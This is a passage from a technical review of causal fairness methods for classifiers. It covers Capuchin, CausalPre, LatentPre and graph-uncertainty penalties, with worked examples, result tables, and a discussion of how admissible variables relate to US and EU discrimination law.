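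All the methods reduced ROD on both datasets. On Adult, a partial MaxSAT repair that enforced only a small share of the compulsory statements removed almost half of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by about 1%. The bias that remained after repair was mostly not statistically significant and tended to favour women. Matrix factorisation and independent coupling did better than MaxSAT on COMPAS. That dataset has few admissible variables, so the groups of similar people are large and the MaxSAT solver has to process a very long list of statements. Repairing Adult took 12 seconds with independent coupling, 20 with matrix factorisation and 30 to 40 with MaxSAT.

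The repaired data produced much more accurate classifiers on Adult than dropping gender and marital status did. A complete repair could not have had this advantage in principle, because the best classifier would then ignore S and I, just as if they had been dropped. Under independent coupling, it would be the same classifier as one trained without S and I, because the repair does not change the label's distribution given A. Salimi and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately, which let the classifier still use some of the forbidden information. The case for a complete repair is stronger for an organisation that has to publish all its columns.

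They also compared Capuchin with two older methods that aim at demographic parity. On a simplified version of COMPAS, both brought the groups' overall rates closer together but increased ROD, so people with similar criminal records were treated less equally. The comparison favored Capuchin, because ROD measures what Capuchin aims to reduce and the older methods normally transform the test data as well as the training data.

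Salimi and colleagues also measured the commercial tool that scores these offenders' risk, which is itself called COMPAS. The 95% confidence interval for ROD was 0.7 to 0.9 for actual reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for the tool's high or low scores. Compared with comparable white offenders, Black offenders thus had 1.1 to 1.4 times the odds of reoffending, but 2 to 3.3 times the odds of a high score. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the scores are "highly racially biased".

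The gap between the two intervals is large enough to need an explanation, but racial bias in the tool's inputs or weights is only one possibility. The tool may use admissible information that the dataset lacks. Converting a risk estimate into "high" or "low" can also widen a small difference by itself, as Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example showed.

### A broader comparison

*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compares 18 versions of 13 fair classification methods, including Capuchin's MaxSAT and matrix repairs. The comparison is not fully independent, because Babak Salimi co-authored both this paper and the Capuchin paper. It uses the Adult and COMPAS datasets and 1,000 German credit records, with logistic regression as the classifier for all the methods that repair data.

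Capuchin's repairs reduced the total effect of the sensitive attribute on all three datasets, as did the other causal methods. Methods based on purely statistical criteria had unpredictable results and often increased the total effect. Capuchin's reductions are encouraging, but they do not test justifiable fairness, because the total effect includes influence through admissible variables, which Capuchin is supposed to leave unchanged. A total effect of zero amounts only to ∅-fairness. On Adult, most of gender's effect on income runs through variables such as education, occupation and working hours. Islam and colleagues do not measure ROD.

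The causal methods were considerably slower than other ways of preparing data. Unusually, MaxSAT became faster as the number of attributes grew, because the number of constraints rises steeply when there are few attributes. Islam and colleagues also introduced errors into the training data and found that methods that act before or during training often missed their fairness targets, while methods that adjust finished predictions were more robust. The results of data repair also depended noticeably on the classifier used afterwards, despite the usual argument that one repair serves every model.

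### CausalPre: sampling from a fair distribution

Enforcing independence can distort relationships that were never unfair. In a hiring dataset where the employer prefers men to equally strong women, a repair could achieve independence by leaving only strong men and weak women. Hiring would then depend on strength alone, but the data would misrepresent both groups.

CausalPre avoids this by specifying the distribution it wants and drawing a new dataset from it. With W for the "additional" variables, which S does not influence, the target is

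$$P_{\text{fair}} = P(s,i,a,w)\;P(y \mid a,w)$$

The first factor is the original distribution of everything except the label, so strength keeps its real relationship to gender. The second lets the label depend only on admissible and additional variables. Zheng and colleagues first derive a version in which y depends only on its fair causes, but identifying these would require knowing part of the causal graph, so they treat all the variables in A and W as possible causes. This does not make the result less fair if the user has classified the variables correctly.

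Estimating the first factor directly is impossible for wide tables, since 20 attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre instead splits the attributes into small overlapping groups and estimates each group separately. With six attributes, for example,

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_6) \approx P(v_1,v_2)\,P(v_3,v_4 \mid v_1)\,P(v_5,v_6 \mid v_4)$$

The approximation is good when strongly related attributes share a group. CausalPre measures the relationship between each pair by their *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the best groups is NP-hard, so they use a shortcut:

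1. Find weakly related attributes and start a separate group with each.
2. Add every remaining attribute to the group with which it has the strongest relationship, subject to a size limit.
3. Link the groups by copying a few closely related attributes from one into the next, without creating a cycle.
4. Put the label in a group of its own with the fair attributes that are most informative about it.

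The program then fills in a new table one group at a time, drawing each group's values given those it shares with earlier groups.

Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a larger census dataset with 196,130 rows and 28 attributes. They compared it with Capuchin's MaxSAT and matrix repairs and with OTClean, a 2024 method that enforces independence while changing the data's distribution as little as possible. They measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and fairness by the absolute value of the logarithm of ROD, rescaled so that 0 means no discrimination and 1 is the maximum.

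On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced this measure by 77% with logistic regression, 69% with a random forest and 59% with a neural network, while AUC fell by less than 0.7%. CausalPre ran in under two minutes, whereas Capuchin's MaxSAT repair had not finished after eight hours on 32 parallel threads. OTClean ran out of memory on both census datasets. On Adult, CausalPre's AUC was on average 1.67% higher than that of Capuchin's matrix repair, with similar or better fairness. Its processed data also stayed closer to the original, with less than half the matrix repair's *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On COMPAS, its results were comparable to OTClean's.

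The gain in speed is the clearest of these results. In a test on 60 million synthetic records, the time and memory CausalPre needed rose steadily as the number of attributes grew to 70, while the matrix repair ran out of memory at 20 attributes.

Users who want less repair can mix the fair and original distributions in a variant called CausalPre+. The mixture gave a useful trade-off on COMPAS. On the census datasets, where the sensitive attributes are more strongly associated with the label, even a mixture of 99% fair and 1% original data could leave some discrimination.

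### LatentPre: adding a hidden attribute

Under CausalPre's target distribution, declaring a variable inadmissible removes any information it carries about the label beyond what A and W provide. A postcode, for example, may carry information about both race and the local economy, and both are lost. LatentPre is designed to keep the second kind through its hidden attribute, L, which influences the label and some of the inadmissible variables but is independent of S.

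The method first looks for inadmissible variables that stay dependent on the label whichever one or two other attributes it holds constant. It splits these into two groups, I₁ and I₂, that are as nearly independent of each other as possible given the other observed attributes. With I₀ for the remaining inadmissible variables, Zheng and colleagues model the fair world as

$$P(s,i_0,a,w)\;P(l)\;P(i_1 \mid l,s,i_0,a)\;P(i_2 \mid l,s,i_0,a)\;P(y \mid l,a,w)$$

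The split into two groups makes the hidden attribute L identifiable. I₁, I₂ and the label are three clues to L, independent of one another given L and the observed causes. Zheng and colleagues prove that three such clues determine the model, apart from the names of L's states, for almost all parameter values if at least two of the clues have as many possible values as L has states. With only two clues, different models could produce the same data.

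Nobody has recorded L, so LatentPre estimates it by *expectation-maximisation* (EM). The procedure starts from random probabilities and alternates between two steps:

- The *expectation* step calculates how likely each state of L is for each record.
- The *maximisation* step recalculates every probability in the model, counting each record towards the states of L in proportion to those likelihoods.

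Suppose L has two equally likely states. In state 1, a person's values for I₁, I₂ and the label have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and in state 2 they have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each state's three probabilities by its own probability of one half gives 0.12 and 0.012, so the record counts as 0.91 of a person in state 1 and 0.09 of a person in state 2. LatentPre repeats the steps until the fit barely improves or it reaches 800 rounds, then draws a new dataset from the model and deletes the column for L.

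If the model is correct, the identifiability theorem guarantees that the distribution determines the parameters. EM may still fail to find them, because it can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal. The theorem also does not show that L corresponds to anything real, such as the state of the local economy.

Zheng and colleagues simulated disputed attributes by randomly choosing useful variables from the admissible or additional set and marking them inadmissible. They simulated missing attributes by deleting variables chosen the same way. They did this to one variable in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD. The table gives the average reduction in rescaled ROD and the loss in AUC, both relative to the unprocessed data.

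| Dataset | Disputed: discrimination | Disputed: AUC | Missing: discrimination | Missing: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

With disputed attributes on Census-KDD, AUC was 2.2% higher than with the best of the other methods, which now included CausalPre. On Adult, allowing L more than one state raised the neural network's AUC by up to 14.66% with a disputed attribute and 3.68% with a missing one. A single state is equivalent to having no hidden attribute, so the gain comes from L. The method can be slow, though. Its longest run took 2,573 seconds (about 43 minutes), while CausalPre finished some datasets in under two seconds.

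The same gain in AUC shows the flaw in LatentPre's fairness guarantee, because the classifier can learn about L only from the inadmissible variables. ROD still fell because the label no longer depends directly on S or the inadmissible variables, but it did not fall to zero.

### Measuring fairness without the true graph

Nobody knows the true causal graph of Adult, COMPAS or Census-KDD, and whether a classifier is K-fair usually depends on that graph. For example, predicting the effect of fixing everyone's education and switching their gender requires knowing how occupation, hours and marital status would respond. The experiments on these datasets therefore cannot establish that any classifier was justifiably fair. A low ROD does not establish it either, because ROD can overstate or understate unfairness.

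The part of the definition where K contains all the inputs other than S can be tested without a graph, by changing S in each record and checking whether the prediction changes. Any classifier that never receives S passes this test automatically. Islam and colleagues include it as a measure of individual discrimination.

The accuracy figures have a different weakness, because they compare predictions with the original test labels, which contain the bias that the repair is meant to remove. If an employer rejected strong female candidates in the past, a classifier that correctly recommends such candidates will be scored as less accurate. A small drop in AUC may therefore mean that a method preserved useful information or that it preserved some of the bias. The LatentPre experiments add another uncertainty because the disputed variables were chosen at random. They show that a hidden attribute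 can recover predictive information from a variable labelled inadmissible, but not whether that information was free of bias.

Synthetic data avoid these problems in principle, because the experimenter writes the equations that generate them. Zheng and colleagues generated 50,000 records from a six-attribute graph, processed them with each method and used standard software to infer a graph from the result. Only the graph inferred from CausalPre's output kept all the fair arrows and none of the unfair ones. In a similar test of LatentPre, with two of the seven attributes deleted, the inferred graph included a hidden attribute that took the place of the missing two, but the method also removed one real arrow and added a false one.

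These tests examine the processed data and depend on software that infers the graph from independences in that data. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the processed records, use the known equations to set S and each relevant K, and compare the classifier's outputs. This would check the definition itself, including whether a fair dataset yields a fair classifier.

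## Working with an unknown or partly known graph

When the true causal graph is unknown, data can still rule out many candidates. The remaining graphs do not always agree on whether a causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision avoids the admissible variables.

### What data can reveal

*Causal discovery* algorithms look for the graphs that best explain the independences in a dataset. Usually several graphs explain them equally well, and these form a *Markov equivalence class*. Li and colleagues cite the rule that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no edge between them.

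A *completed partially directed acyclic graph* (CPDAG) represents a Markov equivalence class in one graph. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in every graph in the class; otherwise it is undirected. Background knowledge, such as the fact that a salary cannot cause a person's sex, can determine the direction of more edges.

Suppose a removals company's classifier uses each applicant's fitness test result (F), which is admissible, and whether their last job was casual or permanent (J), which is not. The sensitive attribute S is disability. In the data, J and F are independent given S, and every other pair is dependent. The company also knows that a test result cannot cause a disability. This leaves the graph J — S → F, with one undirected edge.

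Casual work may be more dangerous and cause disabilities, or disabled people may find it harder to get permanent jobs. Suppose that 20% of applicants are disabled, and that 60% of disabled applicants and 40% of the others come from casual jobs. Of the applicants who pass the test, the company hires 80% of those from permanent jobs and 50% of those from casual ones.

| | If S → J | If J → S |
|---|---|---|
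| Directed paths from S to O | S → F → O and S → J → O | S → F → O |
| Path condition | Fails | Holds |
| Disabled applicants hired if everyone passes | 62% | 66.8% |
| Other applicants hired if everyone passes | 68% | 66.8% |

Both graphs fit the data perfectly, but the classifier is justifiably fair in only one of them.

### When the sensitive attribute has no causes

If no recorded variable influences S, this ambiguity disappears. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, 2022) proved that every other variable is then a descendant of S either in all graphs of the class or in none.

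For the path check, the same reasoning shows that if one graph in the class has a directed path from S to O that avoids A, every graph does. The first arrow of a shortest such path must leave S, because nothing points into S. If another graph in the class reversed the next arrow, two arrows would meet at a variable whose neighbours on the path are not connected, since a connection would have allowed a shorter path. That would be a new v-structure, and equivalent graphs have the same v-structures. This argument fixes each later arrow until the path reaches O, whose incoming arrows the builder of the classifier knows.

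For sex or race, a correct CPDAG is usually enough for the path check once we add the knowledge that no other variable in the data causes the attribute. Undirected edges are a problem for attributes that other variables may cause, such as disability or religion. For example, place of origin may influence religion.

### Sorting variables into descendants and non-descendants

When S may have causes, Zuo and colleagues' 2022 method sorts the other variables into three groups. *Definite descendants* are descendants of S in every graph of the class, *possible descendants* are descendants in some but not all, and *definite non-descendants* are descendants in none. In the removals example, the fitness test is a definite descendant of disability and the last job is a possible descendant.

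A variable can be a definite descendant even if every edge at S is undirected. Suppose S has undirected edges to B and C, there is no edge between B and C, and both cause F. If B and C both caused S, they would form a v-structure at S, which would be detectable from the data. So S must cause at least one of them, and through it F. The general criterion considers the neighbours of S on possible directed paths that reach the target without shortcuts. The target is a definite descendant if S has an arrow into one of these neighbours or if two of them have no edge between them.

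A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants of the sensitive attribute S is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies the path condition, because no directed path leads from S to any of its inputs. Adding admissible variables as inputs does not violate the path condition.

Ensuring fairness with a partly known graph reduces accuracy. In simulations with ten variables and a correct equivalence class, Zuo and colleagues compared three predictors, measuring unfairness as the average change in a person's prediction when S changes.

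| Inputs | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except S | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.000 | 1.137 |

The learned graph sometimes contains no definite non-descendants of the sensitive attribute, which leaves no variables to use. This happened in a credit dataset that Zuo and colleagues studied in 2024, with age as the sensitive attribute.

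### Estimating the gap from a partly directed graph

The 2024 method by Zuo and colleagues keeps all the variables and penalises the estimated violation of A-fairness during training. To estimate the violation, they group variables whose causal order the graph does not determine into blocks, put the blocks in causal order, and estimate the distribution of each block given its parents. They then simulate people under each intervention and compare the predictions for them. In a dataset of 395 students, for example, the mother's job, the mother's education and the father's education form one block, and the calculation does not depend on the directions of the arrows between them.

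The estimate is unique exactly when no undirected edge connects a variable fixed by the intervention to one that is not fixed. This condition can fail even when nothing causes S. For example, suppose department is admissible in the Berkeley graph and the direction of the edge between hobbies (H) and department is unknown. The path check fails whichever way the edge points, because S → H → O avoids department, but the size of the gap depends on the direction.

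In the chess example, if hobbies influence the choice of department, the admission rates in computer science are 41% for men and 29% for women. If instead people take up chess because of their department, assigning everyone to computer science changes how many play chess. If 60% of both the men and the women who apply there play chess, the admission rate would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% for both.

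When the estimate is not unique, Zuo and colleagues list the possible directions of the edges responsible and penalise the average gap across the resulting graphs. In the removals example, the gap is 6 points in one graph and zero in the other, so the average is 3. Li and colleagues instead penalise the largest gap, which is 6. Either penalty is zero only if the gap is zero in every listed graph. However, training balances the penalty against accuracy, and averaging penalises a gap less if it appears in only a few graphs.

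Li and colleagues also avoid listing whole graphs. Adjusting for the parents of S is enough to estimate the effect of S on the output, because every back-door path begins with one of them, so they list only the possible sets of parents. Two undirected neighbours of S can both be parents only if they are connected to each other, since otherwise they would create a new v-structure. If S has three undirected neighbours and no two of these are connected, at most one can be a parent, which leaves four possible sets instead of eight. With background knowledge, they must also check that the chosen directions do not create a cycle.

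For each set of parents, the method weights people by the inverse of the probability of their value of S given those parents. Suppose the last job is a parent of disability. Disabled people make up 3 in 11 applicants from casual jobs and 1 in 7 from permanent jobs, so they receive weights of 11/3 and 7 respectively. After weighting, 44% of the disabled group come from casual jobs, as in the whole pool. The gap of 6 points then disappears, as it should if J → S.

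### Graphs over clusters of variables

A dataset with many variables requires many independence tests, and errors in these tests accumulate. Chikahara reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters, such as "family background" for marital status and relationship. One cluster has an arrow to another if any of its variables causes any variable in the other. An existing algorithm, CLOC, then learns a CPDAG over the clusters.

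Arrows between clusters convey less than arrows between variables. Suppose gender influences strength, education influences memory, and strength and memory belong to a cluster of test results. At the cluster level, gender and education both point into test results, which looks like a collider. But no single test result has both causes, so conditioning on the cluster does not make gender and education dependent. The cluster graph therefore records one of three states for each triplet of neighbouring clusters:

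- "marg" means that dependence passes through the middle cluster until one conditions on it.
- "cond" means that dependence passes only after one conditions on it.
- "never" means that dependence does not pass in either case, as with the test results.

Additional marks record exceptions caused by paths inside the clusters. For example, a *connection mark* indicates that conditioning on a particular cluster opens a path.

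Chikahara finds the possible adjustment sets in three steps:

1. List the possible parents of the sensitive cluster. Two parents that are not connected to each other are allowed if their triplet has the state "never", because their arrows then meet at no single variable. The choice must not create a cycle.
2. If a parent appears in a connection mark, conditioning on it may open another path. Add clusters that block such paths.
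3. If the graph does not determine which clusters to add, split the marked clusters into single variables, learn the graph again and repeat.

In the worst case, the splitting continues until every cluster is a single variable.

### The penalty on the worst case

For each adjustment set, Chikahara uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) to compare the distributions of predictions under the different values of S. The MMD converts each prediction into a vector of features, averages the vectors under each intervention and takes the squared distance between the averages. With suitable features, it detects differences in the shape of the distributions as well as in their means.

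With many groups, comparing every pair is slow. Gender and race together may define ten groups, and so 45 pairs. Chikahara instead compares each group with the average of all the groups, their *barycenter*. If μ_s is the average vector for group s, μ̄ is the average of these vectors and N is the number of groups, then

$$\sum_{s,s'} \lVert \mu_s - \mu_{s'} \rVert^2 = 2N \sum_s \lVert \mu_s - \bar{\mu} \rVert^2$$

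For example, suppose three groups have one-dimensional averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Their barycenter is 0.4, and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.14. Multiplying by 6 gives 0.84. Doubling the sum of the squared differences between pairs gives 2 × (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16), which is also 0.84.

The penalty is the largest total over the adjustment sets, so the classifier has to be fair under whichever set is right. Chikahara replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which makes training more stable.

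The adjustment formula can be wrong when there are admissible variables. In the five-arrow Berkeley graph, hobbies influence both department and decision, so fixing the department requires adjusting for them. But gender also influences hobbies, and adjusting for them removes the influence that the penalty should measure. With equal numbers of men and women, the formula gives 35% for both in the chess example instead of 41% and 29%. Leaving hobbies out gives the rates among people who chose the department, which may also be wrong. No single adjustment set works here, but the block-by-block calculation of Zuo and colleagues does, because it gives each gender its own distribution of hobbies.

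### Assumptions and results of the cluster method

The method assumes that no two recorded features have an unrecorded common cause, that the data are faithful to the cluster graph, and that the user's partition into clusters creates no cycles. For example, if education influences occupation and health influences savings, putting education and savings in one cluster and occupation and health in another would create a cycle. Chikahara calls a partition that creates no cycles an "admissible partition", a term unrelated to admissible variables.

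The main simulations used 15, 30 or 45 variables in clusters of three, with 20 datasets of 5,000 records for each number of variables. On the linear datasets with 45 variables, the cluster method had an unfairness score of 0.020, compared with 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' 2024 method and 0.052 for Li and colleagues' method. Its prediction error was 0.669, compared with 0.671 and 0.764. On the linear datasets with 15 variables, the three unfairness scores were 0.060, 0.069 and 0.069, a small difference given how much the results varied between datasets.

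Chikahara also tested three real datasets: Adult, German credit records, and Open University student records, where disability is the sensitive attribute. Each cell gives AUC followed by unfairness.

| Dataset | No penalty | Zuo and colleagues (2024) | Li and colleagues | Chikahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874, 0.030 | 0.812, 0.015 | 0.764, 0.015 | 0.829, 0.014 |
| German credit | 0.762, 0.173 | 0.756, 0.082 | 0.750, 0.151 | 0.760, 0.065 |
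| Open University | 0.697, 0.061 | 0.641, 0.005 | 0.639, 0.003 | 0.660, 0.001 |

The improvement on the German data is large, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the unfairness scores rely on causal graphs that earlier researchers proposed for these datasets. If those graphs are wrong, the ranking may be wrong too.

### What happens when the graph is wrong

A worst-case penalty covers only the graphs in the learned class, so it offers no protection if the true graph lies outside it. To measure the effect, Chikahara ran all three penalty methods on simulated linear data, once with the correct equivalence class and once with a learned one. The table gives unfairness with the correct class, then with the learned one.

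| Simulated graphs | No penalty | Zuo and colleagues (2024) | Li and colleagues | Chikahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 15 variables | 0.259 | 0.012, 0.069 | 0.019, 0.069 | 0.021, 0.060 |
| Sparse, 30 variables | 0.229 | 0.014, 0.071 | 0.018, 0.072 | 0.014, 0.056 |
| Sparse, 45 variables | 0.081 | 0.018, 0.040 | 0.010, 0.052 | 0.013, 0.020 |
| Dense, 30 variables | 0.099 | 0.015, 0.124 | 0.032, 0.077 | 0.006, 0.040 |
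| Dense, 45 variables | 0.061 | 0.108, 0.302 | 0.012, 0.044 | 0.012, 0.020 |

Learning the graph increased unfairness in every row, often by a factor of three or more. On the sparse graphs, the cluster method was no better than the other methods when all of them had the correct class. Its advantage there seems to come from a smaller increase in unfairness when the graph has to be learned.

On dense graphs, when the class of possible graphs was learned, the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues produced less fair predictions than training with no penalty. Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges at the sensitive attribute, which violate the method's condition for a unique estimate. In their own test, Zuo and colleagues found the method robust to learned graphs, but they used smaller graphs of 10 and 20 variables and supplied the background knowledge that the estimate needed.

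Errors in a learned class can also affect variable selection. Using only definite non-descendants gave exactly zero unfairness when the class was correct, but between 0.024 and 0.079 when it was learned, roughly a third to almost half of the unfairness that remained after withholding only S. Zuo and colleagues report zero unfairness for their method on the student data, but they calculated it with a graph from the same learned class, so the result would have been zero even if that class was wrong.

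Without background knowledge, Li and colleagues' method found the right adjustment sets with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.27. Supplying half of the true arrows raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.40. Knowledge about the arrows around S is therefore worth collecting before training, since more elaborate penalties cannot make up for a missing adjustment set.

A bad partition also weakens the cluster method. When Chikahara deliberately chose partitions that created cycles, the method's unfairness on 30 variables was 0.041, compared with 0.034 for a classifier that did not use the sensitive attributes. The cluster method was still more accurate, with a prediction error of 0.622 against 0.753.

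### Hidden common causes

Hidden common causes do not affect the path theorem if the arrows between the recorded variables are right, but they do affect the search for those arrows and the estimation of gaps from data. All four methods assume there are no hidden common causes.

Suppose that, in the version of College II where the two departments have different standards, a classifier admits whoever passes their department's test. Nobody recorded the applicants' qualification, which influences both their choice of department and their test result. As before, gender affects the decision only through department, so the classifier is justifiably fair.

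A discovery algorithm that assumes no hidden causes will find that gender and test result are dependent, even among people in the same department. It therefore adds an arrow from gender to test result, and the graph fails the path check. An estimate based on this graph is also wrong. In department A, 80% of men and 68% of women pass, so the estimated gap is 12 points, but the true gap is zero because 50% of each gender would pass if everyone had to apply there.

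The opposite error is also possible. In the altered version of College II, which rejected many qualified men, admission rates within each department were equal, so an algorithm would wrongly leave out the arrow from gender to the decision, and the estimated gap would be zero. Exactly equal rates require a numerical coincidence, but with limited data, approximately equal rates are enough to cause the error.

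A *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the verdict. For department A, the estimate of 12 points assumes that people who chose department B would pass A's test as often as people of the same gender who chose A. Suppose instead that their pass rate would be lower by δ, for men and women alike. Of the 100 men, 90 chose B, as did 50 of the 100 women, so the gap after assigning everyone to A is

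$$(0.8 - 0.9\,\delta) - (0.68 - 0.5\,\delta) = 0.12 - 0.4\,\delta$$

The gap disappears at δ = 0.3 and favours women at larger values. An auditor who considers a difference of 30 percentage points implausible can treat the gap as evidence of discrimination. In this college the true differences are 33 points for men and 36 for women, so this auditor would be wrong. The data on gender, department and test results do not determine δ, but measuring qualification for even a sample of applicants would help to estimate it.

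## Choosing the admissible variables: disputes and costs

Even with a correct graph and no hidden causes, whether a classifier is judged fair depends on which variables the user has declared admissible. The path theorem takes this choice as given and does not restrict it.

### One classifier, four verdicts

Suppose the classifier in the five-arrow Berkeley graph also uses the applicant's first name (N) as an input, which adds the path S → N → O. The user then declares one variable after another admissible.

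| Admissible set | Paths from S to O that avoid it | Path condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | S → D → O, S → H → O, S → H → D → O, S → N → O | Fails |
| Department | S → H → O, S → N → O | Fails |
| Department, hobbies | S → N → O | Fails |
| Department, hobbies, name | None | Holds |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the last row, it could reject every applicant with a woman's name and still be justifiably fair, because gender makes no difference once the name is fixed. The same procedure works for any classifier that does not take S as an input.

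Salimi and colleagues let the user decide which variables are admissible. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) similarly says that whether a path is impermissible depends on ethical standards and the domain. Anyone who claims that a classifier is justifiably fair therefore needs to state the admissible set and the reasons for choosing it.

### Relevance and choice

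The most common reason for treating a variable as admissible is relevance to the job. A fire department may test strength because firefighters carry heavy loads, even though the test favours men. But relevance has to mean more than predictive power. In a company that drives women out, a first name predicts how long a new employee will stay, but it is not a qualification.

A second reason is that the applicant chose the value. On this view, a university need not compensate for some people's preference for crowded fields. Choice and relevance can conflict. An applicant chooses a hobby that has nothing to do with the degree, but has limited control over the strength that a job requires. The definition of justifiable fairness depends only on whether a variable is labeled admissible, so two users can agree on one variable for incompatible reasons and then disagree about the next.

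### Business necessity and objective justification

A third reason comes from US employment law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and *disparate impact* means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a *business necessity*. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) translates these doctrines into graphs. Disparate treatment corresponds to the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision, and disparate impact corresponds to influence along other paths that business necessity does not cover. The variables that business necessity covers would then form the admissible set.

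In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use business necessity to connect two statistical criteria that usually conflict. If no variables count as business necessities, the groups should receive equal rates of positive predictions. If all variables do, the requirement becomes predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same average actual outcome in each group. If only some variables do, the requirement falls between these two.

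In their later work on cut-offs, Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of the business necessity defence. *Weak* business necessity allows a decision to pass on the disparity that a path already carries but not to add to it, while *strong* business necessity allows both. Justifiable fairness matches the strong version because it does not limit how strongly the sensitive attribute may influence the decision through an admissible variable.

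These causal criteria match discrimination law imperfectly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that Title VII also forbids decisions in which sex was one motivating factor among several, so a direct effect captures at best part of what the statute bans. Justifiable fairness also has no equivalent of the last step of a disparate-impact case. After the employer has shown a business purpose, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas an admissible variable stays admissible even when there are better alternatives.

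US agencies changed their position sharply in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office wants to require employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

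Other agencies moved in the same direction:

- In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
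- In August the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of the doctrine, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reports. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reasons: such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race.
- The EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

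These steps change what federal agencies enforce, but they do not repeal the disparate-impact liability that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts.

The old and new readings have very different effects on the path condition. If almost any variable with a plausible business use is admissible, the condition forbids little beyond the direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision, and disparate impact becomes almost the same as disparate treatment.

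EU law is stricter. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 and similar directives on sex, religion, disability and age, a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage needs an *objective justification*, meaning that it must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose an employer uses a minimum height to select people for heavy work, although a strength test would select them better. The height rule might satisfy the test that the Office of Legal Counsel proposes because it is convenient, but it should fail the European test because it is not necessary. The same graph and classifier would then have different admissible sets in the US and the EU.

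### Department choice at Berkeley

Salimi and colleagues call using department in admissions decisions a "fair use", Kilbertus and colleagues use department as their example of a resolving variable, and Plečko and Bareinboim write that its use might be considered acceptable. The case for this view is that applicants choose their own departments and each department has to compare the people who apply to it. A committee that ignores gender has no control over how many women apply or how many places it can offer.

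The case against treating department as admissible starts with why applicants choose the departments they do. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe the arrow from sex to department as a summary of social mechanisms, including an upbringing that teaches more boys than girls to see mathematical careers as suitable for them. If those mechanisms are unjust, an admissions process that passes on their effects is not obviously fair. It also matters who makes the decision. A committee takes the number of places as given, but the university sets that number and could move places to oversubscribed departments.

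Treating department as inadmissible sets a demanding standard. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the three-variable Berkeley graph without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness, which makes no exception for department, implies demographic parity. A university that ignored gender and left applicants' choices alone could remove the path S → D → O by giving every department the same admission rate. It would then have to allocate places in proportion to applications, whatever each department's teaching capacity. An auditor could reasonably treat department as admissible when examining an admissions committee but inadmissible when examining the university's budget.

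### Postcodes and test scores

Some variables are hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible because they contain both acceptable and objectionable information. Zheng and colleagues designed LatentPre for such cases and give two examples.

In the first, a lender predicts defaults, with race as the sensitive attribute and wealth as an admissible variable. Postcode correlates with race because of historical segregation. It can also help predict a risk that wealth does not yet reflect, as when a town depends on one large factory that is about to close. Suppose that two racial groups are the same size, that 30% of one and 5% of the other live in the factory town, and that borrowers of a given wealth default 30% of the time there and 8% elsewhere.

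| | Average predicted default rate, first group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses the postcode | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Lender ignores the postcode | 11.85% | 11.85% |

Ignoring the postcode removes the gap, but it makes borrowers elsewhere, including those in the first group, pay for a risk they do not have. Using the postcode puts the burden of the closure on the town, where the first group is overrepresented because of segregation. Causal graphs and default data cannot determine which option is fairer.

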